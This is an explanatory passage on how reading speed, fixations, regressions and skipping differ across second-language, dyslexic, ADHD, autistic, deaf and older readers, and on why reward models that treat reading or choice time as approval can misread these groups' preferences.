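Regressions are harder to interpret than time. In the Chinese study, L2 readers made more regressions per sentence than native readers, 5.33 against 3.32. But they also made more than twice as many fixations, so they made about 19 regressions per 100 fixations, against 27 for native readers. The L2 readers would therefore appear to go back more in a reward model that uses the number of regressions, as the one trained on the GREAT recordings does, and less in one that uses the rate. With the Dutch readers, the rate would show no difference.

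### Rare words and surprising words

The differences so far could all be differences in baseline. To find out whether L2 readers also respond differently to the text, researchers separate the effect of low frequency (the word is rare in the language) from that of low predictability (the preceding words give little hint of it). Both make a word slow to read. In "the doctor listened with her stethoscope", the last word is rare but easy to guess, whereas "window" in its place would be common but surprising.

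A language model can put a number on predictability. If it gives a word the probability p, the word's surprisal is

surprisal = −log₂ p

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. If a reader slows down by 5 milliseconds per bit, the first word adds 5 milliseconds to the reading time and the second adds 30.

Berzak and Levy (2023), in *Eye Movement Traces of Linguistic Knowledge in Native and Non-Native Reading*, applied this measure to the eye movements of 69 L1 and 296 L2 readers of English. The L2 readers spoke Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Portuguese or Spanish as their first language and took a test of English grammar and listening. Everyone read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. For each person, the researchers estimated how much word frequency and surprisal added to the time spent on an average word.

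Rare words added many more milliseconds to the L2 readers' reading times than to the L1 readers', and surprising words added somewhat more. When Berzak and Levy adjusted for each person's overall speed, the difference for surprising words vanished but the difference for rare words remained. The L2 readers' slower overall reading therefore roughly accounts for their extra delay on surprising words, but not for their extra delay on rare words, which reflects a real difference in response.

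Surprisal affected the total time L1 readers spent on a word more than frequency did, while the reverse was true for L2 readers. The lower a reader's score on the English test, the more frequency mattered relative to surprisal. Berzak and Levy call this a trade-off between lexicon and context. Their explanation is that learning which words tend to follow which takes much more experience than learning which words are common, and that a reader must also update expectations from context quickly enough for them to be useful.

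This matters more for reward models than speed does, because it can change which of two answers a person reads longer. Suppose two answers have the same number of words. A formal answer contains 20 rare words and 5 surprising ones, and a terse answer contains 5 rare words and 20 surprising ones. An L1 reader needs 20 seconds for either answer, plus 0.1 seconds for each rare word and 0.2 for each surprising one:

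- formal answer: 20 + 2 + 1 = 23 seconds
- terse answer: 20 + 0.5 + 4 = 24.5 seconds

An L2 reader needs 40 seconds, plus 0.6 for each rare word and 0.3 for each surprising one:

- formal answer: 40 + 12 + 1.5 = 53.5 seconds
- terse answer: 40 + 3 + 6 = 49 seconds

The delays are invented and larger than real ones, but their relative sizes follow the pattern in the data. Even if both people like the two answers equally, a system that counts longer reading as approval will record that the L1 reader prefers the terse answer and the L2 reader the formal one. Dividing each person's times by that person's average changes the size of these gaps but not their direction. A reward model trained on such labels could treat L2 readers' difficulty with rare words as a preference for them.

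Adjusting for proficiency would also be complicated. The effects of frequency and surprisal grow as proficiency falls, but among the weakest readers they level off or even shrink. Berzak and Levy suggest that these readers may start to skim when a text is too hard for them. Each step in word rarity also slows L2 readers by more than the last, perhaps because they don't know many of the rarest words. A correction that adds a fixed number of milliseconds for each step would not account for this increase.

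The evidence for the trade-off is good by the standards of the field. The researchers registered their analyses in advance on half of the participants, and the other half gave much the same results. But the sentences stood alone, so readers had less context than they would in a chatbot's answer. The surprisal values also came from GPT-2, an English language model, whose predictions may be a poor match for what someone still learning English expects.

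### Scripts and first languages

The Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO) lets researchers compare reading across languages and scripts using similar texts. Laboratories around the world record people, mostly students, reading 12 encyclopaedia-style passages in their first language. Five passages are close translations of English originals, and the other seven cover the same topics in every language. The collection now includes 1,189 native speakers and 22 languages, according to the survey *Eye-tracking-while-reading*.

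Siegelman, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 654 readers of 13 languages for *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)*. Average reading speeds ranged from roughly 150 to 350 words a minute across sites. Readers of Basque, which builds long words out of many parts, and of Hindi, which has a visually complex script, made longer fixations and more of them per word. Readers of Chinese skipped more words and went back more often, probably because most Chinese words are only one or two characters long.

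Words per minute is a misleading unit for comparing readers of different languages. In pooled studies, Finnish readers average 195 words a minute and English readers 236. But a Finnish translation uses only about 764 words for every 1,000 in English, so the Finnish reader gets through the same content in 3.9 minutes and the English reader in 4.2. One experiment with matched texts in English, Finnish and Chinese found no significant difference in reading time per sentence, but with only 20 to 25 readers per language, it could easily have missed a small one.

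Language seems to affect where the eyes stop more than how long reading takes. *Oculomotor Behavior of L2 Readers with Typologically Distant L1 Background* (Norkina, Chernova and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first round of MECO, differences between languages explained 46% of the variation in how often readers skipped words but only 13% of the variation in total fixation time. A reward model trained on several languages would probably pick up the language of the answer if it used skipping as a feature, and less so if it used fixation time. For native readers, then, script mostly shifts the baseline, by an amount that depends on the measure.

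A person's first language can also affect how they read a second one. Norkina and colleagues recorded 41 Chinese-speaking learners of Russian and 40 native speakers reading the same 90 Russian sentences, then excluded 10 learners who had misunderstood too much. Long words slowed the learners more than the native speakers, especially the learners who had studied Russian for the shortest time. The researchers attribute this to the change from short Chinese words to long Russian ones. That is plausible, but the study had no learners with a different first language, so anyone new to Russian might show the same effect.

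The Russian results also support the trade-off between frequency and context. Native speakers were more likely to skip a word they could predict. For learners, predictability did not affect skipping, only how long they spent rereading a word. Rare words slowed both groups at first, but only the learners also spent longer rereading them. A system that uses skipping as a feature would therefore detect native readers' response to context but miss that of learners.

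The effect of a reader's particular first language is less clear. In the English data, Berzak and Levy found broadly the same pattern for speakers of all five first languages, although how strongly readers responded to word length and frequency may have differed by language. Proficiency seems to matter more, at least for the trade-off.

### Literacy and reading skill

Most of what researchers know about reading speed comes from university students, who read faster than other people. In a study that tested both, students averaged 248 words a minute and adults from the wider community averaged 218. The range is larger when education varies more. In 1963 Mackensen and Stichler timed 622 adults, from academics to janitors, on excerpts from a German novella. They grouped the readers by education and age, and the groups' average silent reading rates ranged from 211 to 353 words a minute.

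Reading speed is related to language skill even among fluent readers of similar education. In a group of 100 Dutch-speaking undergraduates without dyslexia, spelling scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in silent reading speed (r = 0.51) and vocabulary for about an eighth (r = 0.36). More conscientious students read somewhat more slowly (r = −0.22), so some slow readers may just be careful. General reasoning ability seems to have little effect on speed. Siegelman and colleagues found no correlation between the MECO readers' speed and their scores on a short test of non-verbal intelligence.

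Skills that help at one stage of learning to read may matter less at another. *Joint effects of individual reading skills and word properties* (Yan and Pan, 2023) studied 57 children with no known reading problems at one Beijing primary school. In third grade, children's skill at dividing a string of characters into words predicted how long their fixations lasted. In fifth grade, how fast they could name a series of digits predicted it instead. The samples were small, but the result suggests that two people can read slowly for different reasons.

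Adults with low literacy have been studied much less, although their reading behaviour may be among the most misleading. Their baseline clearly differs. Earlier studies that Norkina and colleagues cite found that these adults, when reading their own language, take longer, make more and longer fixations, and skip fewer words, as L2 readers do.

They probably also respond differently to rare words. In experiments on recognising single words, word frequency had a stronger effect on people with smaller English vocabularies, among both native and L2 speakers. If the same holds for whole texts, the trade-off would affect anyone who has read relatively little in the language of the answer, including native speakers whom a developer would be unlikely to treat as a separate group.

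### Variation within groups and between them

Reading speed often varies more within groups than between them. In one study, 48 keen readers timed themselves on a book of their choice and averaged 260 words a minute, with a standard deviation of 87. The Dutch readers' slowdown in English would take about 44 words a minute off that average, which is half a standard deviation. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen L2 reader would be faster than a randomly chosen L1 reader about 36% of the time. The true overlap is probably somewhat smaller, because some of the 48 people read harder books than others. Far fewer L2 readers are likely to be faster than a native reader in the Chinese study, where the gap is much larger.

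Wide variation in reading speed within a group does little harm to a reward model if the group's slow and fast readers have the same preferences. The speed gap between first- and second-language readers is smaller than this variation in cases like the Dutch one, but it consistently gives one group more weight, and that group's preferences may differ from the other's.

The label "L2 reader" is also too broad to base a correction on. It covers both the most proficient readers in the English data, whose eye movements Berzak and Levy could hardly tell apart from native speakers', and students who read 61 words a minute. A developer who shortened every L2 reader's times by 20% would make the most proficient readers look faster than they are, and the weakest would still look more than three times as slow as an average native reader.

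## Reading with dyslexia, ADHD, autism or deafness, and in old age

Dyslexia, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), autism, deafness and old age can change how people read in different ways. Adults with dyslexia take about 50% longer than other adults to read the same text, while many deaf people read faster than hearing people. Older readers of English read more slowly than young ones but skip more words. A reward model that treats longer reading times as approval would therefore give some of these groups too much weight and others too little.

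### Dyslexia

Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty in reading words accurately and fluently despite normal teaching and intelligence. It affects roughly 5 to 10% of people. *Visual and Oculomotor Function in Developmental Dyslexia* (Martinez-Perez, Oliveira and Baltazar, 2026) pooled 26 studies, most of them on children. Readers with dyslexia made more fixations and regressions than others of the same age. Their fixations were about 90 milliseconds longer and their saccades were shorter. The direction of these differences is more trustworthy than their size, because the studies used different tasks and their results varied widely. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

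The differences look smaller in adults who read aloud. Premeti, Isel and Bucci (2025), in *Eye Movements of French Dyslexic Adults While Reading Texts*, recorded 20 university students with dyslexia and 20 without. The students read a magazine article and a meaningless text that French clinicians use to test for dyslexia. Those with dyslexia took 35% longer. They made 1.62 forward fixations per word, against 1.39 for the others, and slightly more regressive ones. But both groups' fixations lasted about 270 milliseconds, and the dyslexic students' saccades were not significantly shorter.

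The meaningless text slowed the students with dyslexia more than the others. The study's averages imply that students with dyslexia took 14% longer per word on it than on the article, compared with 7% for the other students. As with second-language readers and rare words, dividing each person's times by their own average would therefore not remove the whole difference between the groups. Readers with dyslexia would still spend disproportionately long on a confusing answer.

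Rossier-Bisaillon, Robidoux and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Eye Movement Profile of Dyslexic Readers*, gave the same meaningless text to 10 adults with dyslexia and 14 without. The readers with dyslexia were slower by about one standard deviation and looked at more of the words, but they did not make more fixations per word or more regressions. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Reading aloud may also hide differences, because the eyes have to wait for the voice. The groups still differed clearly on common words, which the adults without dyslexia often skipped. Those with dyslexia were about as likely to look at a common word as at a rare one.

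Chatbot users normally read silently. The Danish CopCo corpus includes natural silent reading by people with dyslexia, and Franzen, Stark and Johnson (2021), in *Individuals with dyslexia use a different visual sampling strategy to read text*, studied the same kind of reading in English. They recorded 35 adults with dyslexia and 32 without as they read paragraphs of about 150 words. The readers with dyslexia averaged 171 words a minute and the others 255, but the groups showed no sign of differing in their answers to simple questions about the text. At these speeds, a 200-word answer would take readers with dyslexia 70 seconds and the others 47. The readers with dyslexia also had longer fixations (a median of 224 milliseconds against 202), made shorter saccades and skipped fewer words. *Parafoveal processing and transposed‐letter effects in dyslexic reading* found almost the same slowdown,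 with dyslexic readers taking about 49% longer per sentence, although their saccades were not reliably shorter.

As with L2 readers of Chinese, whether people with dyslexia go back more often can depend on whether one measures the number of regressions or their share of all eye movements. In the English paragraphs, they made more regressions per text, but the share was about the same as for other readers. Among the Italian children in *The eye-voice lead during oral reading in developmental dyslexia*, regressions made up 28% of saccades for those with dyslexia and 15% for the others. A count also mixes long regressions, which help readers rethink what a passage means, with short ones, which correct a badly aimed saccade (Inhoff, Kim and Radach, 2019, *Regressions during Reading*). Only the long ones seem likely to reflect the quality of an answer.

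### Reading difficulty or faulty eye control?

How a developer could correct for these patterns depends on their cause. If people with dyslexia simply had poor control of their eyes, subtracting a fairly constant amount from their reading times might be enough. But if their eyes move differently because the words are hard for them to read, the difference will grow with the difficulty of the answer, so subtracting a constant won't correct for it.

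Most of the evidence suggests that the unusual eye movements seen in dyslexia come from difficulty with reading, not from a defect in eye control. Researchers can test this by comparing children with dyslexia with younger children who read equally well. In *Parafoveal Processing and Transposed‐Letter Effects in Developmental Dyslexic Reading*, children with dyslexia took 7.1 seconds per sentence, younger children at the same reading level took 6.4, and children of the same age without dyslexia took 4.4. Forward fixations lasted 288, 282 and 245 milliseconds respectively. The children with dyslexia thus moved their eyes much like other children at the same stage of learning to read, which would be unlikely if a defect in eye control were the cause.

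Another test compares reading with a similar visual task that has no words. In *Eye movements and postural control in dyslexic children performing different visual tasks*, children read a text and scanned rows of Landolt rings, which are circles with a small gap. Those with dyslexia had longer fixations than other children on the text but not on the rings. However, they made more forward saccades in both tasks, which reading difficulty alone does not explain.

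*Dyslexics' Fragile Oculomotor Control Is Further Destabilized by Increased Text Difficulty* defends the opposing view. On the meaningless French text, adolescents with dyslexia aligned their eyes less well during saccades than other adolescents did, and 35% of their saccades were regressions, compared with 28% for the others. On an easier text, neither difference was significant. These results could mean that weak eye control fails under strain, or that the strain of reading disturbs otherwise normal eye control.

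Other findings leave open the possibility of a visual cause. Franzen and colleagues found that readers with dyslexia made twice as many stray saccades up or down the page as other readers, about one per paragraph, as if they had lost their place. Martinez-Perez and colleagues conclude that problems coordinating the eyes may contribute in some people, although ordinary eyesight is no worse in dyslexia. Reading difficulty probably explains most of the average pattern, but it may not explain the eye movements of every reader with dyslexia.

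### ADHD and autism

ADHD makes it hard to sustain attention and control impulses. Few studies have examined how people with ADHD move their eyes while reading. *Oculomotor deficits in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, a review of 12 studies of children, cites only one on reading rate, in which children with ADHD made more fixations and read more slowly.

Results from simpler tasks are more consistent. *Pattern of Oculomotor Findings in Children with Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* describes an experiment in which 53 children with ADHD and 44 without tried to keep their eyes on one point. Those with ADHD made more large, unwanted saccades. *Effects of word length and word frequency* describes another in which participants aged 6 to 59 had to look at a target as soon as it appeared. Those with ADHD took longer to react, and their reaction times varied more.

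If reading times vary in the same way, they are weaker evidence of what the person prefers. Suppose two people each spend an average of 10 seconds longer on the answer they like better, but their reading times also vary by chance, with a standard deviation per answer of 5 seconds for the first person and 20 seconds for the second. If this variation follows a bell curve, the first person will spend longer on the preferred answer about 92% of the time, and the second only about 64%. Adjusting for average speed would not make the second person's reading times more reliable, because that person's average may be typical.

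Mind-wandering is another source of error, since the eyes can keep moving along the lines while the reader thinks of something else. According to *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, people in general mind-wander for around 20 to 40% of the time they spend reading. One explanation, the cascade model, is that when attention drifts, the reader first responds less to features of the words, such as how common they are, and then fails to build the meaning of sentences and of the whole text. People with ADHD plausibly mind-wander more often, but the 20 to 40% estimate does not come from research on ADHD.

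In autism, the main reported difference comes after the first reading. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Subtle Cognitive Processing Differences*, a review, reports that autistic adults repeatedly reread a text after finishing it, while other adults do not. An experiment in the *ECEM 2017* conference abstracts (2017) found a similar pattern. Participants read pairs of sentences in which a word such as "bird" referred back to a typical example, such as a pigeon, or an unusual one, such as a penguin. The unusual example slowed autistic and non-autistic adults equally when they first reached "bird", but the autistic adults were more likely to reread the text.

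The evidence that autistic readers reread more is thinner than the evidence for dyslexia. According to the review, many studies never ran the analysis that would reveal rereading, so it is unclear how general the pattern is. Its cause is also uncertain. The reviewers suggest that autistic readers may need to reread to form a coherent picture of the text. *Inferential Processing in Autistic and Non-Autistic Readers* discusses regressions as a possible sign that readers are checking what they have read against what they know, and notes that readers are at least partly aware of going back. If autistic readers do reread more, the difference would show up in total reading time but not in measures of the first pass through an answer.

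### Deaf readers

Deaf people who have used a sign language since early childhood often read well, though many people assume that deaf people read poorly because they cannot sound out words. *Identifying the visual and linguistic sources of reading efficiency* (Schotter, Milligan and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 deaf users of American Sign Language with 109 hearing people who did not sign. The deaf signers read English at an average of 325 words a minute and the hearing readers at 261. At those speeds, a 200-word answer would take the deaf signers about 37 seconds and the hearing readers about 46. The two groups scored similarly on an untimed reading comprehension test.

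*Presenting the Signers' Eye-movements in English Reading (SEER) Corpus* (Cooley, Emmorey and colleagues, 2025), from much the same research team, shows the eye movements behind this. It covers 41 deaf signers and 101 hearing readers, recorded on 200 sentences. The deaf signers skipped 49% of words on the first pass, against 42% for the hearing readers, and made fewer regressions (18% against 22%). Their fixations were about 13 milliseconds shorter.

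Reading faster may have made the deaf signers slightly less accurate. They answered 87% of the questions about the sentences correctly, compared with 94% for the hearing readers. Cooley and colleagues attribute the gap to bilingualism, since people who divide their time between two languages have less experience of each. The gap was smaller in the study by Schotter and colleagues (91% against 94.5%), and the faster deaf readers were no less accurate than the slower ones. The faster deaf readers also tended to score higher on the untimed test (r = 0.40), whereas speed and test score were unrelated among the hearing readers. Hasty reading therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the difference in speed.

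Nathalie Bélanger and Keith Rayner proposed one of the two main explanations for the deaf signers' efficiency, which is that skilled deaf readers go directly from a word's spelling to its meaning, without going through its sound as hearing readers often do. In support of this, *Reading with deaf eyes* describes an experiment by Bélanger and colleagues in which deaf readers, skilled or not, showed no sign of using the sounds of words when they read sentences.

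The other explanation is that deaf signers take in more text at each fixation. Researchers test this with a moving window, which shows normal text around the point where the eye lands and masks the rest. They widen the window until reading no longer gets faster, and that width is the reader's span. In earlier experiments by Bélanger and others, skilled deaf readers used text up to 18 characters to the right of the fixation, compared with 14 or 15 for skilled hearing readers.

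Schotter and colleagues did not find that deaf signers had wider spans on average. They masked either the letters outside the window or the spaces between words, to separate recognising words from seeing the layout. The deaf signers used letters up to 9.2 characters away and the hearing readers 9.0, and the spans for spaces were also similar. The span for letters was more closely related to speed among the deaf signers, with each extra character associated with 19 more words a minute, compared with 11 among the hearing readers. This difference was no longer significant without the three deaf signers with the widest spans. A wide span may therefore explain why some deaf signers read exceptionally fast, but it probably does not explain the whole group's advantage.

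Deaf signers also do not fit the usual pattern for second-language readers, although English is a second language for many of them. Cooley and colleagues found that rare nouns, verbs and other content words slowed deaf signers no more than they slowed hearing readers. This is probably because ASL has no commonly used written form, so all their reading practice is in English. A developer who assumed that deaf signers read like typical second-language readers, or that a disability makes reading slow, would adjust their reading times in the wrong direction.

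This does not apply to all deaf people. Schotter and colleagues cite research in which deaf people who did not sign, or who learned to sign late, were not unusually efficient readers. Among deaf children who sign, vocabulary in both sign and speech predicts how they read, according to *Deaf Child Signers’ Reading Behaviors*.

### Old age

In *Are Older Adults More Risky Readers?* (2022), Zhang, Warrington and colleagues pooled 102 experiments that compared young adults with people over 60. Of these, 54 used alphabetic scripts, mainly English, and 48 used Chinese. The table gives the average for older readers minus the average for young ones.

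| Measure | Alphabetic scripts | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sentence | +0.4 seconds | +2.6 seconds |
| Average fixation | +13 milliseconds | +30 milliseconds |
| Fixations per sentence | +1.0 | +7.6 |
| Regressions per sentence | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Words skipped | +4 percentage points | −12 percentage points |

Older people read more slowly than younger people in both alphabetic scripts and Chinese, but they skip more words in alphabetic scripts and fewer in Chinese. A reward model that learned how age affects skipping from English readers would therefore get the effect backwards for Chinese readers. The reason for the difference is unclear. Zhang and colleagues suspect that complex characters and the lack of spaces between words make older Chinese readers more careful, but no experiment in their analysis tested both kinds of script.

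The extra skipping in English gave rise to the "risky reading" account. In this account, older readers make up for slower processing by guessing the next word from context and a partial glimpse of it. They can skip the word if the guess is right, but have to go back if it is wrong. This would explain why they both skip more and make more regressions.

If the account is correct, older readers should be especially ready to skip words that are easy to guess, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this. Both age groups skipped common words and predictable words more often, and the increase was about the same in each group. The test was weak because only seven experiments in alphabetic scripts had varied how common a word was, and only three had varied how predictable it was. The estimate for predictability is so imprecise that the effect could differ between the age groups by several percentage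 points in either direction.

Older readers may also skip more words because they guess a word from its length and first letters, skim for the gist, or let their attention drift more often. *Effects of Aging, Word Frequency, and Text Stimulus Quality on Reading* mentions the possibility that they adjust their saccades less flexibly when a passage becomes difficult. In one experiment, older readers' extra skipping shrank when the researchers asked harder and more frequent questions about the text. Chatbots don't test users on what they have read, so the extra skipping may well occur when older people read chatbot answers.

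Whatever its cause, this pattern could give conflicting signals to a reward model that uses several features, because an older English reader's total time would suggest careful reading while the skipped words would suggest skimming. Rare words also slow older people more than young people, by about an extra 32 milliseconds per word in alphabetic scripts, so a correction for overall speed would again be incomplete.

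### Readers who leave little usable gaze

Some people read without leaving a meaningful record of where they looked. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that turns text into speech or braille. Their gaze, if a camera can detect it, is unrelated to the answer, and their listening time depends on the speech rate they chose. At 300 words a minute, a 200-word answer takes 40 seconds whether or not the listener likes the answer. Listeners might reveal more by stopping the speech early or replaying a sentence, but a system built around gaze would not record either. Some sighted people with dyslexia also listen to text, so the same user may read one answer and listen to the next.

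People with low vision may magnify the screen until only a few words fit on it. They then have to move the magnified view along each line, often with the mouse, so their mouse movements mostly reflect the magnification. An eye tracker will also match their gaze to the wrong words if it doesn't account for which part of the page is visible.

Nystagmus, an involuntary and often rhythmic movement of the eyes, interferes with eye tracking itself. To calibrate an eye tracker, a person has to look steadily at a series of points. The software then identifies fixations as moments when the eye is nearly still. Someone with nystagmus may fail the calibration, or pass it and produce saccades unrelated to the text.

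Reading research doesn't help much in estimating the size of these errors because it mostly leaves such people out. Zhang and colleagues included only experiments whose participants had no reported eye disease, although cataracts and similar conditions are common in old age. Rossier-Bisaillon and colleagues excluded anyone with an eye-movement disorder or uncorrected poor sight.

### How well a label predicts one person's reading

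These groups overlap with other readers, as L1 and L2 readers do with each other. The last column of the table estimates how often two random people, one from each group, would differ in the opposite direction from the group averages, for example because the person with dyslexia is the faster reader. The estimates assume that each group follows a bell curve, and they use results from Franzen and colleagues for dyslexia and from Schotter and colleagues for deafness.

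| Groups compared | Measure | Gap in standard deviations | Pairs that go against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with and without dyslexia | Reading speed | 1.9 | 9% |
| Adults with and without dyslexia | Average fixation duration | 1.1 | 22% |
| Adults with and without dyslexia | Regressions per text | 0.8 | 28% |
| Adults with and without dyslexia | Words skipped | 0.4 | 39% |
| Deaf signers and hearing readers | Reading speed | 0.7 | 33% |

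Dyslexia therefore predicts reading speed fairly well but barely predicts skipping. The link can be weaker in children. In *Eye-Movements in a Text Reading Task*, which compared children with dyslexia, children born preterm and typical readers, the group a child belonged to explained only about 11% of the variation in the number of fixations.

Even for speed, a correction based on diagnosis would miss most of the people who need it. In the English study, the midpoint between the two groups' average speeds is 213 words a minute. If speeds follow bell curves, about 86% of readers with dyslexia read more slowly than that, and so do about 19% of other readers. In a group of 1,000 people that includes 100 with dyslexia, the upper end of the usual estimates, the slow readers would be about 86 people with dyslexia and 173 without. The correction would miss those 173, two thirds of the slow readers,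 although their reading times distort the data in the same way.

Many people with dyslexia also do not know they have it. Rossier-Bisaillon and colleagues note that adults often compensate with a large vocabulary, general knowledge and clues from context, so their difficulties can go unnoticed. The age of diagnosis varies too, averaging 7 among the French students Premeti and colleagues tested and nearly 13 among the adults with dyslexia in the English study.

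Researchers tend to exclude people with more than one condition so that they can study each condition separately. Premeti and colleagues turned away a volunteer who reported symptoms of ADHD, and many of the studies that Martinez-Perez and colleagues pooled also excluded people with ADHD. *Visual Search in Chinese Children With Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, which includes children with both dyslexia and ADHD, cites earlier work that found long fixations and short saccades in dyslexia but disjointed scanning in ADHD. The two patterns may not simply combine in someone who has both conditions.

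Because reading speed is fairly stable, a person's own reading history is a better guide to it than a label such as "dyslexic" or "deaf". When reading speed was compared between two halves of the sentences in the SEER corpus, its reliability was 0.92 for hearing readers and 0.93 for deaf signers, where 1 would be perfect. For the percentage of regressions (eye movements back to earlier text), reliability was only 0.75 and 0.51, respectively. A few dozen sentences may therefore be enough to establish how fast someone reads, but not how often they normally go back.

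## Why the same reading time can mean liking, difficulty or indecision

Someone's reading history can show how fast they usually read, but not why they spent longer than usual on a particular answer. They may have enjoyed it, struggled with it, or had trouble deciding whether it was better than another one. A reward model should treat these cases differently, but the recorded time doesn't distinguish them.

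### A simple model of reading time

It helps to write the time a system records as a sum:

recorded time = baseline + a × difficulty + c × liking + noise

The baseline is the time a reader would need for an easy answer of the same length that they felt neutral about. The number a is how many seconds each extra point of difficulty adds for this reader, and c is the same for liking. Noise covers everything else, such as interruptions and lapses of attention. The sum leaves out some of what happens in real reading, such as readers spending less time on a hard answer because they give up, but it is enough to show where interpretations go wrong.

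A reward model has to estimate liking from the total reading time alone. This requires values for the other terms, and a model fitted to everyone's data uses much the same values for everyone. That works only under measurement invariance, the condition that the same behaviour indicates the same preference in every reader group. Here, it means that the groups have the same baseline, a and c. If only the noise differs, the noisier group's times are less informative but not biased.

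Differences in baseline reading speed are the easiest to see. Suppose a system counts a reader as satisfied once they have spent 30 seconds on an answer. In that time, a reader at the average rate of 238 words a minute gets through 119 words, and a reader at 120 words a minute gets through 60. On a 200-word answer, the system therefore counts the average reader as satisfied after about 60% of the text and the slower reader after 30%. On a 100-word answer, the average reader finishes in 25 seconds and isn't counted as satisfied, however good the answer was. The slower reader takes 50 seconds and is counted as satisfied even if the answer was useless.

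Comparing two answers of equal length that the same person has read removes the baseline:

difference in time = a × difference in difficulty + c × difference in liking + noise

The values of a and c still matter. Suppose a fluent reader and a language learner both like answer A one point more than answer B, and A is one point easier. Each point of liking adds 2 seconds for both readers (c = 2), while each point of difficulty adds 1 second for the fluent reader (a = 1) and 3 seconds for the learner (a = 3). Ignoring noise, the fluent reader spends 2 − 1 = 1 second longer on A, while the learner spends 3 − 2 = 1 second longer on B. A system that treats longer reading as approval would therefore wrongly infer that the learner prefers B, though it would be right about the fluent reader. Dividing each person's times by their own average would not correct this error.

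Reading researchers have good evidence that difficulty slows some readers more than others. Rare words disproportionately slow second-language readers, and meaningless text does the same to readers with dyslexia. Much less is known about how liking a text affects each reader's reading time, since reading experiments usually test whether participants understood a text and seldom ask whether they liked it.

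### Studies disagree about the direction

Chang and colleagues interpret longer reading as liking, and they say this is why their random forest relied heavily on features that measure time. But a feature's importance shows only how much the forest uses it, not in which direction it shifts the prediction. They describe the direction for a different feature instead, the furthest character reached. The further someone had read into the right-hand answer, the more likely the forest was to predict that they preferred it, although the effect levelled off at both ends. Reading further usually takes longer, so this supports their interpretation indirectly.

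The task may also have influenced reading times. Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, and they read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. When the screen showed only one answer, they finished it early and returned to parts they had already read. They may have done some of that rereading just to fill the required time.

Chang and colleagues gave the forest information about when one of the five most active workers was reading, but it either went unused or made the predictions worse. This suggests that reading time might mean much the same for different readers. If lingering meant liking for one worker and difficulty for another, identifying the worker should have improved the predictions. However, 695 pairs from dozens of workers are probably too few for the forest to learn a separate interpretation for each person.

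The results from GREAT, the laboratory dataset of students reading chatbot answers, are harder to interpret. He and colleagues wrote down in advance how they expected each eye measure to relate to text quality, then estimated each relationship in a separate regression. The coefficients for the two time measures refer to their logarithms.

| Measure | Expected on better texts | Coefficient | Found on better texts |
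|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time per pixel | Less | +0.885 | More |
| Number of regressions | More | +0.015 | More |
| Total fixation time | Less | −0.519 | Less |

The predicted chance that a text had the top score rose from 7% at the lowest dwell time per pixel to 74% at the highest. It fell from 68% at the lowest total fixation time to 30% at the highest.

He and colleagues count the dwell time result as support for their hypothesis because they argue that longer attention shows deeper engagement. They may be right, but their hypothesis as worded linked quality to faster and smoother reading, which is the reverse. Explanations of this kind can fit almost any result. The researchers interpret the extra effort behind regressions as engagement and the extra effort behind long fixation times as difficulty, without an independent measure of either.

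As in the analysis of OASST-ETC, the scores came from people other than the readers, although the paper's stated main outcome is the students' own scores. The study used only 39 texts, and its regression models have no term for the individual text, so many readings of the same text count as separate pieces of evidence about quality. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the published figures.

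These results also cannot show whether the direction differs between readers, because the analysis used a separate baseline for each student but assumed the same relationship between time and quality for all of them. None of the students was strictly a native speaker of English, and their proficiency ranged from basic to advanced. Native speakers might show a different pattern.

Text length doesn't easily explain the opposite signs, even though a longer text takes more total time without taking more time per pixel. Texts with higher total surprisal scored better, and total surprisal grows with length, which suggests that the longer texts were the better ones. If so, total fixation time should also have risen with quality.

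The simple model of reading time offers another possible explanation. The answers that people like may be easier than the rest in one collection and harder in another, for instance because they contain more information. The learner from the earlier example has an a of 3 seconds and a c of 2. For each point of liking, this learner spends 1 second less on an answer if that point comes with one point less difficulty, but 5 seconds more if it comes with one point more. Such a difference between texts might help explain why the readers in OASST-ETC spent less time per word on the better answers, while the students in GREAT spent more time per pixel on them. A developer who works out whether longer reading signals more or less liking in one set of answers therefore cannot assume that the same holds in the next.

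### How long people take to choose

When someone has to pick one of two answers, a long delay may mean they found the answers about equally good. Psychologists usually describe such choices with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for answer A moves the tally up and evidence for answer B moves it down. The tally fluctuates randomly, but on average it drifts at a rate v, the difference between how much the person values A and B. The person chooses A when the tally reaches a boundary b and chooses B when it reaches −b. A cautious person has a high boundary because they want more evidence before choosing.

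A strong preference means a fast drift and so, on average, a quick choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives this as a main theoretical reason for using response times in reward models, since a choice alone shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly.

The probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), where σ is the logistic function. When b = 1/2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with v as the difference in scores. Only the product of b and v can therefore be inferred from choices. Someone who picks A 88% of the time may have preference strength v = 1 and caution b = 1, or v = 1/2 and b = 2. Response times distinguish these two people, because the more cautious one takes four times as long on average.

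The formula for recovering v takes only a few steps to derive. Let Z be +1 if the person chooses A and −1 if they choose B, let T be the time they take, and let E[ ] stand for the average over many repetitions. When the person stops, the tally stands at b or −b, which is b·Z. The tally has also drifted at rate v for a time T, and the random movements average out to zero. The two averages must agree, so b·E[Z] = v·E[T], and therefore

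v = b·E[Z] / E[T]

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) built an estimation method on this ratio of average choice to average time in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. They tested it on people choosing between a smaller amount of money now and a larger amount later. For each person, they fitted a model to 100 choices and used it to predict 40 others. The predictions were wrong about 6% of the time, which was better than those of a model trained on the choices alone. The conditions suited the method because the options took little time to read and each person had their own model, so one person's caution could not distort the estimate for another.

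### Slow and careful readers look nearly indifferent

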